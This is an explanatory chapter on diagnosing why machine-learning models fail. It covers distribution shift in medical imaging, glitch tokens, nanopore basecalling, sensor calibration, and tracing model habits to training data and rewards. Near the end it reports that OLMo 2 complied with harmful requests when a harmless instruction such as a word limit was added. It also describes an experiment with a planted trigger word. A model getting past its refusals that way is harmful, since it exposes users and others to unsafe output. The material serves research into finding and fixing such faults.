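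But *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) reports much smaller effects. Three models graded prostate cancer on slides from three scanners. Average agreement between scanners ranged from 0.905 to 0.956, measured with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Most slides got the same grade every time, and most of the rest differed by one grade. A trace of the scanner therefore doesn't guarantee a serious error, so the swap is worth doing for each model and task.

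### Whether the mistake follows the device

To interpret a sensor swap, you need to compare which inputs the model gets wrong as well as the error rates. Suppose a model misreads 12 of 100 slides on each of two scanners. If it misreads the same 12 both times, the cause is more likely to be the training examples, the labels or the difficulty of the slides than a difference between the scanners. If only two of the misread slides are the same, the model's answers differ between scanners on 20 slides, even though the error rate is the same. Some answers might change even between two scans on the same machine, so you also need repeat scans for comparison.

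Often nobody can record the scene again, and the only evidence is an archive. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, found a way to test whether errors follow the source of an image. They used 2,000 image patches of five types of cancer from five medical centres and ten pathology models. For each patch, they looked at the 50 others with the most similar representations and calculated

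robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same medical centre

An index above 1 means that cancer type has more influence than the centre on which images a model treats as similar. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and a simple classifier could identify the centre from its representations 99.3% of the time.

That is still only evidence of a trace, so de Jong and colleagues examined the mistakes. They classified patches by their neighbours, so they could see which images had led to a wrong answer. For two cancer types, they had images from all five centres, so if the centre didn't matter, about one in five of the misleading images should have come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. The share was higher for every model, and for Phikon-v2's closest neighbours it was above 95%.

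This is good evidence that the errors follow the centre, but centres differ in more than their scanners. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) also lists staining, surgical techniques and laboratory protocols, and the patients may differ too. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later evaluation of 20 models found that none was fully robust. Correcting for some of these differences, by standardising the stain colours and adjusting the representations for each centre, did not eliminate the drops in performance.

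### The tokeniser as an input pipeline

Language models have an input pipeline too. Before a model receives any text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. Developers usually build the list by starting from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging neighbours that often occur together in a sample of text. They then train the model, often on different text.

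Glitch tokens, or under-trained tokens, come from strings that are common in the tokeniser's sample but missing from the model's training text. Each such string gets its own token, but the model never learns how to use it. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp". When a user types one of these strings, the model may produce garbled text or make something up.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, showed how to find under-trained tokens without trying every string. A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. In many models, training adjusts a token's input embedding mainly when the token appears in the text. The embedding of an unused token either stays close to its small starting values or shrinks toward zero, so an unusually small embedding suggests that a token is under-trained. For models that use the same embeddings for input and output,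 Land and Bartolo looked for tokens whose embeddings resemble those of tokens known to be unused. They then tested the most suspicious 2% with repetitive prompts that would make the model very likely to produce a normal token. A token failed if the model gave it a probability below 1%.

OLMo's training data is public, which allowed a direct test of the explanation. The suspicion scores closely tracked how often each token appeared in that data, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones. A check of all 49,575 tokens confirmed 191 as under-trained. Of these, 175 were among the 2% of tokens with the highest suspicion scores, so checking only that 2% missed 16.

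Comparing models that share a tokeniser helps show where the mismatch comes from:

| Model | Tokeniser | Under-trained tokens confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's | 67 of 999 tested |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2's | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-J | GPT-2's | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX's | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 | GPT-NeoX's | 178 of 993 |

GPT-NeoX's developers built its tokeniser from the same dataset they used to train the model, and the model has very few under-trained tokens. OLMo uses the same tokeniser but different training data, and has many more. Likewise, "SolidGoldMagikarp" was among the confirmed under-trained tokens for GPT-J and Phi-2, but not for GPT-2 itself. These models differ in other ways too, but the tokeniser alone can't explain why OLMo has more under-trained tokens than GPT-NeoX.

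Models that share a tokeniser can still have different glitch tokens. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which use the same tokeniser, had 65% of their glitch tokens in common. Llama 2 models of different sizes, which share both a tokeniser and training data, had only 34% in common. Overlap in glitch tokens is therefore evidence of a common tokeniser, but a lack of overlap is poor evidence against one.

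Later work has looked for repairs and for faster ways to find these tokens. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) summarises several detectors, including GlitchMiner, which searches for tokens that leave the model especially uncertain about its prediction. *GlitchPatch* (2026) repairs the problem without changing the model, by splitting the text around the faulty token differently. This is also a useful diagnostic test, much like sending one raw scan through two reconstruction filters. If the model handles the same string normally in smaller pieces, the problem is the token and not what the model has learned about the string.

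### Using errors as a measurement

Geneticists have used a model's systematic errors to detect chemical modifications in DNA and RNA. Sequencing machines from Oxford Nanopore pull a strand of DNA or RNA through a tiny pore and record an electric current, which depends on the few chemical letters in the pore. A neural network called a basecaller turns the current into a sequence of letters. Cells attach small chemical groups to some letters, and this changes the current. An ordinary basecaller can only output the four standard letters, so it tends to make mistakes at the modified letters or next to them.

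Liu, Begik and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate detection of m6A RNA modifications in native RNA sequences*, used these mistakes to find m6A, a common modification of the letter A. They made two versions of synthetic RNA containing every possible five-letter sequence, one with ordinary A and one with only m6A. The modified version produced many more errors, mostly at the letter A, and repeating the experiment gave similar errors. Their program, EpiNano, uses the rates of wrong and missing letters and the basecaller's quality scores to tell modified from unmodified sites, and it was 88–91% accurate on synthetic RNA. Classifying sites by their average current was much less accurate.

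They then tested EpiNano on yeast and, as a control, on a strain without the gene needed to make m6A. At known m6A sites, the extra errors appeared in normal yeast and were largely absent in the control. This is close to an ideal test because the machine and the basecaller stayed the same and only the suspected cause changed. A control is important because errors also cluster for other reasons. *Nanopore-Based Detection of Viral RNA Modifications* mentions genetic variation within a sample and long runs of the same letter as causes.

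EpiNano's 87.8% accuracy in yeast is misleading because only 363 of about 61,000 candidate sites were known to have m6A. A program that called every site unmodified would have scored over 99%. EpiNano found 117 of the 363 sites, or 32%, and flagged more than 6,000 others, some of which may have been real sites that earlier methods had missed. The detection rate was low partly because EpiNano had trained on RNA that was entirely modified or entirely unmodified, whereas usually only some of the RNA copies are modified at a given site.

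The same kind of error can make two samples of the same strain look different when doctors use bacterial DNA to trace an outbreak. *Oxford Nanopore Technologies R10 sequencing enables accurate cgMLST-based bacterial outbreak investigation* found 208 wrong letters in *Neisseria* bacteria. Of these, 74% were at methylated positions, where the cell had attached a methyl group, and another 10% were one letter away from such a position. *Accurate bacterial outbreak tracing with Oxford Nanopore sequencing* describes a simple test of whether methylation is the cause, in which researchers copy the DNA in the laboratory before sequencing it. The copies have the same letters but no methylation, and sequencing them reduced the false differences between samples.

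Changing the training data can also remove the errors. Wick, Judd and Holt (2019), in *Performance of neural network basecalling tools for Oxford Nanopore sequencing*, trained basecallers on DNA from the group of organisms they wanted to study. This improved accuracy, mostly by reducing errors at methylated sequences. Newer basecallers seem to have largely solved the problem for some bacteria, and *Accurate and reproducible whole-genome genotyping for bacterial genomic surveillance* reports almost no errors with a recent one.

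These improvements also made the errors less useful as a measurement. In 2024, Oxford Nanopore replaced its RNA pore, chemistry and software. *Assessment of nanopore RNA modification calling in human cell lines* (Ghohabi Esfahani, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new systems on RNA from the same human cell line. If the basecaller often writes C instead of U at a site, this is a sign of another modification, pseudouridine. The number of sites with this error in at least 20% of reads fell from 7,795 with the old system to 334 with the new one.

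Basecallers can also stop making an error because they have learned to ignore the modification, so the lack of an error can be evidence about the training data too. Cruciani, Delgado-Tejedor and colleagues (2025), in *De novo basecalling of RNA modifications at single molecule and nucleotide resolution*, noticed that the standard basecaller's probabilities hardly differed between A and m6A. They suspected that its training RNA had come from living cells and contained m6A labeled "A". When they trained a basecaller only on unmodified RNA, the difference became much clearer, as this explanation predicts.

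The successors to EpiNano include modified letters among their possible outputs. Cruciani and colleagues first tried to train one on synthetic RNA that was either fully modified or fully unmodified. It learned a shortcut and labelled every A in a stretch of RNA the same way. They got better results with RNA from human cells, using a separate program to label which individual molecules carried m6A.

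Oxford Nanopore's basecaller, Dorado, now detects eight modifications. Ghohabi Esfahani and colleagues found that it was about 94–98% accurate on synthetic RNA with known modifications. At three pseudouridine sites, Dorado reported the modification in 90–97% of reads, while the older sign of the modification, a C called in place of a U, appeared in only 2–22%.

Results from real cells are less reliable. *A Comparative Evaluation of Computational Models for RNA modification detection* found that Dorado detected about 92% of known m6A sites, but about 40% of the sites it reported were false. Part of the disagreement may come from the reference methods. Ghohabi Esfahani and colleagues compared two published datasets produced with the same laboratory technique on the same cell type, and found that only 37% of the sites in either dataset were in both. They recommend subtracting the false positives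 that Dorado reports on unmodified RNA. *Calibrated analysis framework for nanopore direct RNA sequencing*, a more recent evaluation, also recommends strict filtering and adds a control in which a drug blocks the enzyme that makes m6A.

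## Working out what changed when a model fails in a new setting

Several things besides equipment can change when a model moves to a new setting. A hospital that buys a pneumonia detector may have different scanners from the hospital that supplied the training images, older patients, less pneumonia, and radiologists with a stricter definition of a case. Any of these differences could make the model less accurate, and each calls for a different repair. They often occur together, so choosing repairs requires working out how much of the lost accuracy each one accounts for.

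### Kinds of shift

Let X be the input, such as an X-ray, and Y the correct answer. You can write the probability of any combination of the two in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X) = P(Y) × P(X given Y)

P(X) describes how common each kind of input is, and P(Y) how common each answer is. P(Y given X) is the chance of each answer for a particular input. Researchers classify distribution shifts by which of these changes, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, still uses the three standard categories:

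| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | A practical cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | The new hospital has older patients |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | Pneumonia is rarer but looks the same when it occurs |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X) | P(X), in the simplest case | Radiologists adopt a stricter rule for what counts as pneumonia |

A change in P(Y) can make a much larger share of a detector's alarms false, even if sick and healthy lungs look the same as before. Suppose a detector catches 90% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 20% of patients without pneumonia. If 34% of X-rays show pneumonia, as at Mount Sinai, 70% of its alarms are correct, but that falls to 4% if only 1% of X-rays show pneumonia.

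The categories overlap. If pneumonia becomes rarer, an ambiguous X-ray is also less likely to show pneumonia, so P(Y given X) has changed too. "Label shift" is still the simpler description, because the lower rate of disease explains the change in P(Y given X).

A change of equipment can also belong to more than one category. A new scanner changes the images and therefore P(X). If it adds a haze that looks like fluid in the lungs, a hazy image is now weaker evidence of fluid, so P(Y given X) changes as well.

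### Detecting a shift

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common choice for a single number, such as age. You compare the share of patients below each age at the two hospitals and take the largest gap. Suppose the largest gap is at 60, with 40% of patients below that age at home and 25% at the new hospital. With 200 patients from each hospital, a gap above about 14 points would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, so this 15-point gap counts as a shift. With 10,000 patients from each, a gap of two points would be enough.

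Testing directly for differences between old and new images doesn't work well because images contain too many pixels. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of reducing each image to a few numbers before testing. The best method overall was to run the classifier on both sets of images and compare the probabilities it gave to each class. On simulated shifts in handwritten digits and small photographs, this detected 47% of shifts with 100 new images and 79% with 10,000. They also trained a separate network to tell old images from new ones and checked whether it did better than guessing. That detected only 21% of shifts with 100 images, but it also shows which images are most typical of the new setting.

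A detected shift may be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on objects photographed from one side and tested it on the same objects from the other side. They detected the shift, but the classifier did just as well. They even found a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. This didn't reduce accuracy either. A shift can also make the task easier. In *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a model that predicted income from 1994 US census data was 9.5 percentage points more accurate on women than on men, although its examples came from men.

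Tests on the inputs can also miss a harmful shift. If radiologists adopt a new labelling rule, the X-rays stay the same, so no test on the X-rays alone can detect the change.

To find out whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest obtaining correct labels for the images that look most typical of the new setting and measuring the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the images. These images may be harder than the rest, so I expect the check to be better at detecting a problem than at measuring its size.

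Much of the research on distribution shift stops at detecting it. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) found that most research doesn't assess how a shift affects performance, and that most methods for correcting a degraded model ignore the cause. Some newer monitoring tools address these gaps. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) counts a shift as harmful only if the model's average loss rises too far above its original level. *WATCH* (2025) runs two monitors, one for the inputs alone and one for the inputs and answers together. If both raise an alarm, *WATCH* diagnoses an extreme covariate shift, and if only the combined monitor does, it diagnoses a concept shift. This rule could misdiagnose a concept shift that coincides with a large change in the inputs.

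### Dividing up a loss of accuracy

Suppose a model gets 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard cases right at home, where 80% of cases are easy. Its overall accuracy is 90%. At a new site, it gets 93% of easy cases and 63% of hard cases right, and only half the cases are easy, so its overall accuracy is 78%. It has lost 12 points, partly because there are more hard cases and partly because it does worse within each group. To separate the two, you can calculate what the accuracy would be if only one of them had changed:

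| | Home performance (95% and 70%) | New performance (93% and 63%) |
|---|---|---|
| Home mix (80% easy) | 90% | 87% |
| New mix (50% easy) | 82.5% | 78% |

If you change the mix of cases first, accuracy falls to 82.5%, so the mix accounts for 7.5 points of the drop and worse performance for the other 4.5. If you change performance first, accuracy falls to 87%, so worse performance accounts for 3 points and the mix for 9. The mix accounts for more in the second calculation because the accuracy gap between easy and hard cases is 30 points at the new site, compared with 25 at the original site.

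The Shapley value, from game theory, averages each factor's contribution over the possible orders. It assigns 8.25 points to the mix and 3.75 to worse performance. These add up to 12 and don't depend on an arbitrary choice of order, but they aren't the gains to expect from a repair. Restoring the home mix alone would gain 9 points, and restoring home performance alone would gain 4.5.

Some methods use a fixed order instead. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), a paper on credit scoring, first checks whether a change in the mix of borrowers explains a model's decline, then checks for covariate shift, and attributes the rest to the model. In the example, checking the mix first would attribute 4.5 points to the model, while the opposite order would attribute 3.

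Real inputs have many features, and some kinds of input may occur at only one site. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing the sites on the kinds of cases they have in common. They train a classifier to predict which site a case comes from, using only its features. With equal numbers of cases from both sites, each home case gets a weight equal to the probability that a case like it comes from the new site, and each new case gets the probability that it comes from home. Cases that could easily have come from either site therefore count most. After this reweighting, both sites have the same "shared" mix, and the loss of accuracy splits into three parts:

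1. home accuracy − home accuracy on the shared mix
2. home accuracy on the shared mix − new accuracy on the shared mix
3. new accuracy on the shared mix − new accuracy

Part 1 is large if the new site has more of the familiar cases on which the model already did badly. Part 2 measures the effect of a change in P(Y given X), because the inputs are the same on both sides of the comparison. Part 3 is large if the model does badly on cases that were rare or absent at the original site. In the example above, the shared mix is about 68% easy, and the three parts are 2.9, 3.6 and 5.5 points. Parts 1 and 3 together attribute 8.4 points to the change in mix, which is close to the Shapley value.

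Cai and colleagues tested this on models that predict from US census data whether someone has a job. They built in the causes themselves, so they knew what the method should find:

| Training data | Tested on | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education | Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Only people aged 25 or under | All ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Too many people aged 25 or under | All ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

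The standard errors were at most about 1.3 points, so the main cause is clear in each row. The best repair differed too. When young people were too common in the training data, giving more weight to the older people already in it raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. When the data had no older people, Cai and colleagues had to add some, which raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

They also used the method to find out why a training technique called DANN had failed on satellite images. DANN is meant to make a network represent images from different settings similarly. It reduced the loss due to changed inputs from 7.4 points to 1.7, but the loss due to a changed relation between the network's features and the answers rose from about zero to 5.3 points, so the total hardly improved.

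### Attributing the loss to causes

If P(X) has changed, you may still want to know whether the reason is the patients' ages or their blood pressure. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, start with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The graph splits the data into mechanisms, one for each variable given its causes. A simple graph for deaths in intensive care might give

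P(age) × P(vital signs given age) × P(death given age and vital signs)

Each mechanism has a home version and a new version, so there are eight combinations. Zhang and colleagues reweight the home data to estimate the model's loss under each one. A mechanism's share is its Shapley value, which is the change in loss when that mechanism switches to its new version, averaged over every order in which the mechanisms can be switched. If the weights are accurate, the shares add up to the total change in loss, and a mechanism that hasn't changed has a share of zero.

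We can't determine the causal graph from the data alone. Suppose a model predicts Y as half of X, and the average of both variables rises from 0 to 2. The change began with X if X causes Y, and with Y if Y causes X. The model's average squared error rises by exactly 1 in both cases, but a different mechanism is responsible in each.

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the American Midwest and tested on 250 patients from the South. They had removed some older patients from the training data, so age should have contributed to the increase in error. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase to age. When they added older patients and retrained the model, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. This supports the diagnosis, though the two figures needn't match because a Shapley share doesn't measure how much fixing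 a cause would reduce the gap.

The method is less specific for images. On tissue slides from five hospitals, it attributed most of the lost accuracy to a change in the distribution of images, P(X), and little to a change in the distribution of labels for a given image, P(Y given X). But the graph treated each image as a single variable, so the result can't distinguish a new scanner from different staining or different patients.

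In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) used brain scans of 53 people with multiple sclerosis to separate the effects of images and labelling on model performance. They measured how well the models' outlines of lesions matched those drawn by experts. When they switched to a different expert, their method attributed 7.4% to the labelling and 1.6% to the images. When they switched to a different imaging centre, it attributed 6.5% to the images and 2.6% to the labelling. The method identified the right cause on average, but the spread around each figure was larger than the figure itself, so a single comparison could easily point to the wrong cause.

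An average can also hide a severe problem in a small group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method that looks for subgroups with a large drop in performance, much as slice discovery does for errors at one site, and then tests which variables explain the drop. The user has to choose in advance the smallest group and the smallest drop worth reporting.

### When the methods break down

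All these methods need overlap between the two settings. Suppose two out of 1,000 patients at the home site are over 80, compared with 30% at the new site. To imitate the new site, each of those two patients has to count 150 times, so the estimate depends heavily on two people. If the home site has no patients over 80, no weighting can help. Cai and colleagues avoid extreme weights by concentrating on cases found in both settings, but they can't tell whether P(Y given X) also changed for the remaining cases. The 17.2 points in their table could include such a change, because the training data had nobody over 25 to compare with.

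Unrecorded variables can change the diagnosis. In the West Virginia example, Cai and colleagues deliberately left out education, which affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland. As a result, people who looked the same in the data had different chances of having a job in the two states, and the method correctly identified a change in P(Y given X). With education included, a model trained only on West Virginia reached 70% accuracy in Maryland, up from 61%. If education had been recorded from the start, much the same difference would have been described as a covariate shift.

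The correct answers at the new site are often missing too. A bank, for example, may not learn for months whether a borrower will default. *ShapShift* (2026) explains changes in a model's predictions rather than in its accuracy, but predictions can change for good reasons. Other methods estimate accuracy at the new site from older, labelled data, which requires an assumption about what has changed.

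*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when an assumption about what changed is wrong. The model in the paper predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded listening can fall because customers listen less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because a database fault replaces some records with zeros, which doesn't. The paper compares two ways of estimating the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1. Reweighting assumes that the customers have changed, while optimal transport, which matches new records to old ones, assumes that only the recording has changed.

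| What really changed | Average error of reweighting | Average error of optimal transport |
|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault zeroed half the records | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both had changed, assuming that the model was as accurate as before gave an error of 0.06, smaller than that of either method. Leest and colleagues recommend using the system's logs to identify which records a fault affected. They then reproduce the fault in the old data and reweight that data using only variables the fault couldn't have affected. In their experiments, handling the two causes separately generally improved the estimates, but the approach only works if someone has logged the fault.

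### The pneumonia model's missing advantage

The pneumonia model that Zech and colleagues described in 2018 is a good example of why the starting point matters. Its drop from 0.931 at the two training hospitals combined to 0.815 in Indiana looks like a failure on unfamiliar patients, but the scores within each hospital suggest otherwise:

| Trained on | Tested at the NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
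|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals did about as well in Indiana as it did at Mount Sinai alone, and better than at the NIH alone. In Indiana it mainly lost the benefit of the hospital shortcut. False alarms followed the same pattern when the cut-off was set to catch at least 95% of cases. The model flagged 29% of patients without pneumonia in the combined test set, but 77% in Indiana and 77% at the NIH alone.

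The two models that were each trained on a single hospital are better evidence of a real loss in performance. Each did significantly worse at the hospital the other was trained on. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but there were so few pneumonia cases there that a moderate loss could have gone undetected.

In their controlled experiment, Zech and colleagues also reversed the imbalance, making pneumonia common in the NIH images and rare in the Mount Sinai ones. The model scored 0.849 on the two hospitals combined and 0.683 in Indiana, so the shortcut didn't depend on which hospital's images had more pneumonia.

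The effects of the other differences are harder to determine. Mount Sinai's patients were 63 years old on average, compared with 47 at the NIH and 50 in Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable machines, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. The labelling rules also differed. Zech and colleagues say they couldn't fully assess these factors. Reweighting the images with Cai and colleagues' method would probably not have helped, because a network could identify the hospital almost perfectly, so hardly any images could have come from more than one hospital. The method also needs a separate loss for each patient, whereas Zech and colleagues' score compares pairs of patients.

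### Air-quality sensors that fail when moved

Cheap air-quality sensors react to several gases at once, as well as to temperature and humidity. Engineers often correct for this by placing the sensors next to an accurate reference station and training a model to predict the station's measurements. The corrected sensors tend to become less accurate when moved. The hardware could be the cause, because cheap sensors drift with age and vary from unit to unit.

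In *The Relocation Problem of Field Calibrated Low-Cost Sensor Systems*, Tancev and Pascale (2020) found another explanation when they reanalysed measurements from a busy street in an Italian city. They trained a neural network, a random forest and a linear model to predict four pollutants, and all three explained about 85% of the variation. The neural network predicted benzene best, although there was no benzene sensor. It made almost no use of the carbon monoxide sensor, even though carbon monoxide was one of the four pollutants.

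The pollutants on that street rose and fell together, presumably because most of them came from traffic, so one gas could be estimated from a reading for another. The models had learned the street's typical mixture of gases as well as how the sensors respond. If benzene is always a twentieth of nitrogen dioxide on the street, a model that relies on this ratio will underestimate benzene next to a leaking petrol tank, even if every sensor works perfectly. P(Y given X) has changed because nobody recorded the source of the pollution.

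All three algorithms relied on only a few sensors, which is evidence that the learning method wasn't the cause. But Tancev and Pascale didn't move any sensors themselves, and ageing could also have contributed. The pollutants were less closely linked in two other published datasets, so the problem may be milder elsewhere. Tancev and Pascale propose calibrating sensors in a laboratory, where technicians can vary each gas independently, but they didn't test this.

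Later studies comparing sites support the explanation. *Data-Driven Calibration and Reference-Free Drift Detection for Multi-Modal Sensor Systems* summarises a study of 22 monitoring sites in which a calibration for fine particles transferred better between sites with similar kinds of pollution than between sites merely close together. It also cites work in which complex models outperformed simple ones at the original site but not after a move to a new one.

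Time can matter as much as place. *How Accurate Are Low-Cost Air Quality Sensors?* followed sensors at two London sites, 1.6 km apart, until February 2026. The calibration for fine particles transferred between the sites with little loss. The nitrogen dioxide calibration, trained on data from April to October, stopped working at both sites in the following months, although nobody moved the sensors. Either winter air or ageing hardware, or both, could have caused this. Testing the old sensors beside new ones of the same type, with the same calibration, would help to separate the two causes, because only the old sensors should fail if age is the cause.

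## Tracing a mistake back to training examples and rewards

When a model makes the same mistake in every setting, and its inputs and answer key are sound, the most likely cause is its training. Large language models learn from trillions of words and then from large numbers of scored answers, so you have to find the examples or rewards that could have taught the mistake before you can test whether they did. OpenAI did much of this work when its own models kept mentioning goblins. This quirk isn't a factual error, but the investigation is unusually well documented.

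### The goblins

In November 2025, users complained that OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.1, was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how staff checked the model for verbal tics, including two words that a safety researcher had noticed. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words had become more common, not just more noticeable, but this might have been because users were asking about different things.

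Mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the "Nerdy" one produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Per response, mentions were about 78 times as common with Nerdy as elsewhere (66.7/2.5 divided by 33.3/97.5). If the model had simply picked up a trend from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly. However, the Nerdy setting's prompt included an instruction to be playful, which could have been enough to produce the mentions. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also talk more about fantasy games.

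In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a task, a reward signal scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI checked how the rewards scored answers to the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher. Users' choice of topics can't explain this, because the tasks were the same. The higher scores also mean that training could have strengthened the habit beyond anything requested in the prompt.

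OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the advantage. The answers that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so the reward may have favoured playfulness and increased mentions of goblins only as a side effect. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same answers and scoring them again would have tested this without any retraining.

The Nerdy prompt couldn't explain why the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, although the reward applied only with it. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from responses with the prompt to responses without it. That is plausible, but mentions would also rise in parallel if some other part of training encouraged them regardless of the prompt.

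The habit could also pass from one model to the next, because developers reuse a model's answers as examples for later training. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit no longer depended on that setting. Reused answers are a likely reason, but GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the old reward may also have contributed.

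A cleaner test would have trained four versions of the model from the same checkpoint, each with several random seeds: one with both the reward and the reused creature examples, one with only the examples, one with only the reward, and one with neither. If OpenAI is right about the spread, removing only the reward should reduce mentions of goblins even in answers written without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI instead removed the reward and filtered the examples together, and it reports no results from a model trained afterwards. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt, which can suppress the goblins whatever caused them.

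### Removing the suspects and retraining

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) reports such a test on a small language model with a planted habit. During reinforcement learning, some answers earned a bonus if they contained the nonsense word "QZXBT", which the model was learning to produce whenever a prompt contained "frobnitz". Nautiyal then retrained the model without the answers that had earned the bonus. In three runs with different seeds, the frequency of the habit fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points. Removing the same number of other answers at random had no effect.

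The rewards therefore strengthened an existing habit. Nautiyal had first shown the model ten worked examples of the link between the two words. In one run, the model still produced "QZXBT" in about 65% of tests after the removal. The goblin habit may also have existed before it was rewarded, since a reward can only strengthen something a model already does occasionally.

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, traced a fault that nobody had planted in OLMo 2, an open language model. The model refused harmful requests but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit. The fault appeared after a training stage that used 378,341 pairs of answers to teach the model to prefer the "accepted" answer in each pair to the "rejected" one.

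To find the responsible pairs, Xiao and Aranguri recorded the model's internal activity while it processed harmful answers and refusals, and calculated the average difference between the two. They did the same for the accepted and rejected answers in each training pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely the two differences matched. Many of the top pairs were mislabeled, with the accepted answer complying with a harmful request and the rejected one refusing. Xiao and Aranguri then changed 30,000 pairs and retrained the model. Before the change, 7.6% of the original model's responses to the test prompts were harmful.

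| Change | 30,000 random pairs | 30,000 top-ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the pairs | 6.7% harmful | 2.9% harmful |
| Swap "accepted" and "rejected" | 5.0% harmful | 1.7% harmful |

The removals are good evidence that the top-ranked pairs caused much of the fault. The swaps led to the lowest rate, but swapping random pairs also helped, so part of that improvement didn't depend on finding the right pairs. Simpler methods also worked. When a language model ranked the pairs by how much more toxic the accepted answer was than the other, removing only 3,000 of them reduced the rate to 3.5%.

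### Estimating influence without retraining

Retraining takes too much compute to repeat for every suspect training example. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs to measure the effect of removing each of 50 examples, one at a time. It used 50 seeds to average out the randomness of training, and with each seed it did one run with all the examples and 50 runs that each left one out. Data attribution methods try to estimate such effects without retraining for each removal.

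The best-known approach uses influence functions. Imagine that every training example has a weight, normally 1, and that removing the example sets its weight to 0. Let f be the trained model's loss on some output. To study a mistake, you can choose the wrong answer as that output, so f is high when the model finds the wrong answer unlikely. The influence function measures how f would respond to a tiny change in each weight w, and assumes that the response continues in a straight line down to 0:

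predicted rise in f after removal = sum of −∂f/∂w over the removed examples

If ten examples each have a score of 0.03, removing all ten should raise the loss on the wrong answer by 0.3. The difficulty is that ∂f/∂w depends on the whole training process. The usual approximation is

score = gradient(output)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × gradient(example)

A gradient lists how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the model's parameters. If the two gradients point the same way, learning the example also makes the output more likely. H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the training loss, which is roughly how firmly the rest of the data holds the parameters in place. The Hessian is far too large to calculate for a modern network, so practical methods approximate it. The formula also relies on mathematical conditions that neural networks don't meet.

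Datamodels avoid these formulas. As Xiao and Aranguri summarise the method, researchers train thousands of models on different subsets of the data and fit a linear predictor to the results:

predicted output = constant + sum of the effects of the included examples

This measures the effect of actual retraining, but it takes a lot of compute. Both approaches add up the separate effects of training examples, which can mislead if the data contains near-duplicates. For example, if either of two articles is enough to teach a model a false claim, removing one changes little, even though removing both changes a lot.

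### How good the estimates are

The standard test of a data attribution method is the linear datamodeling score, which Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) define in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. You remove random subsets of the training data, retrain the model each time, and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes. A score of 1 means the method ranked the removals perfectly, and 0 means it did no better than guessing.

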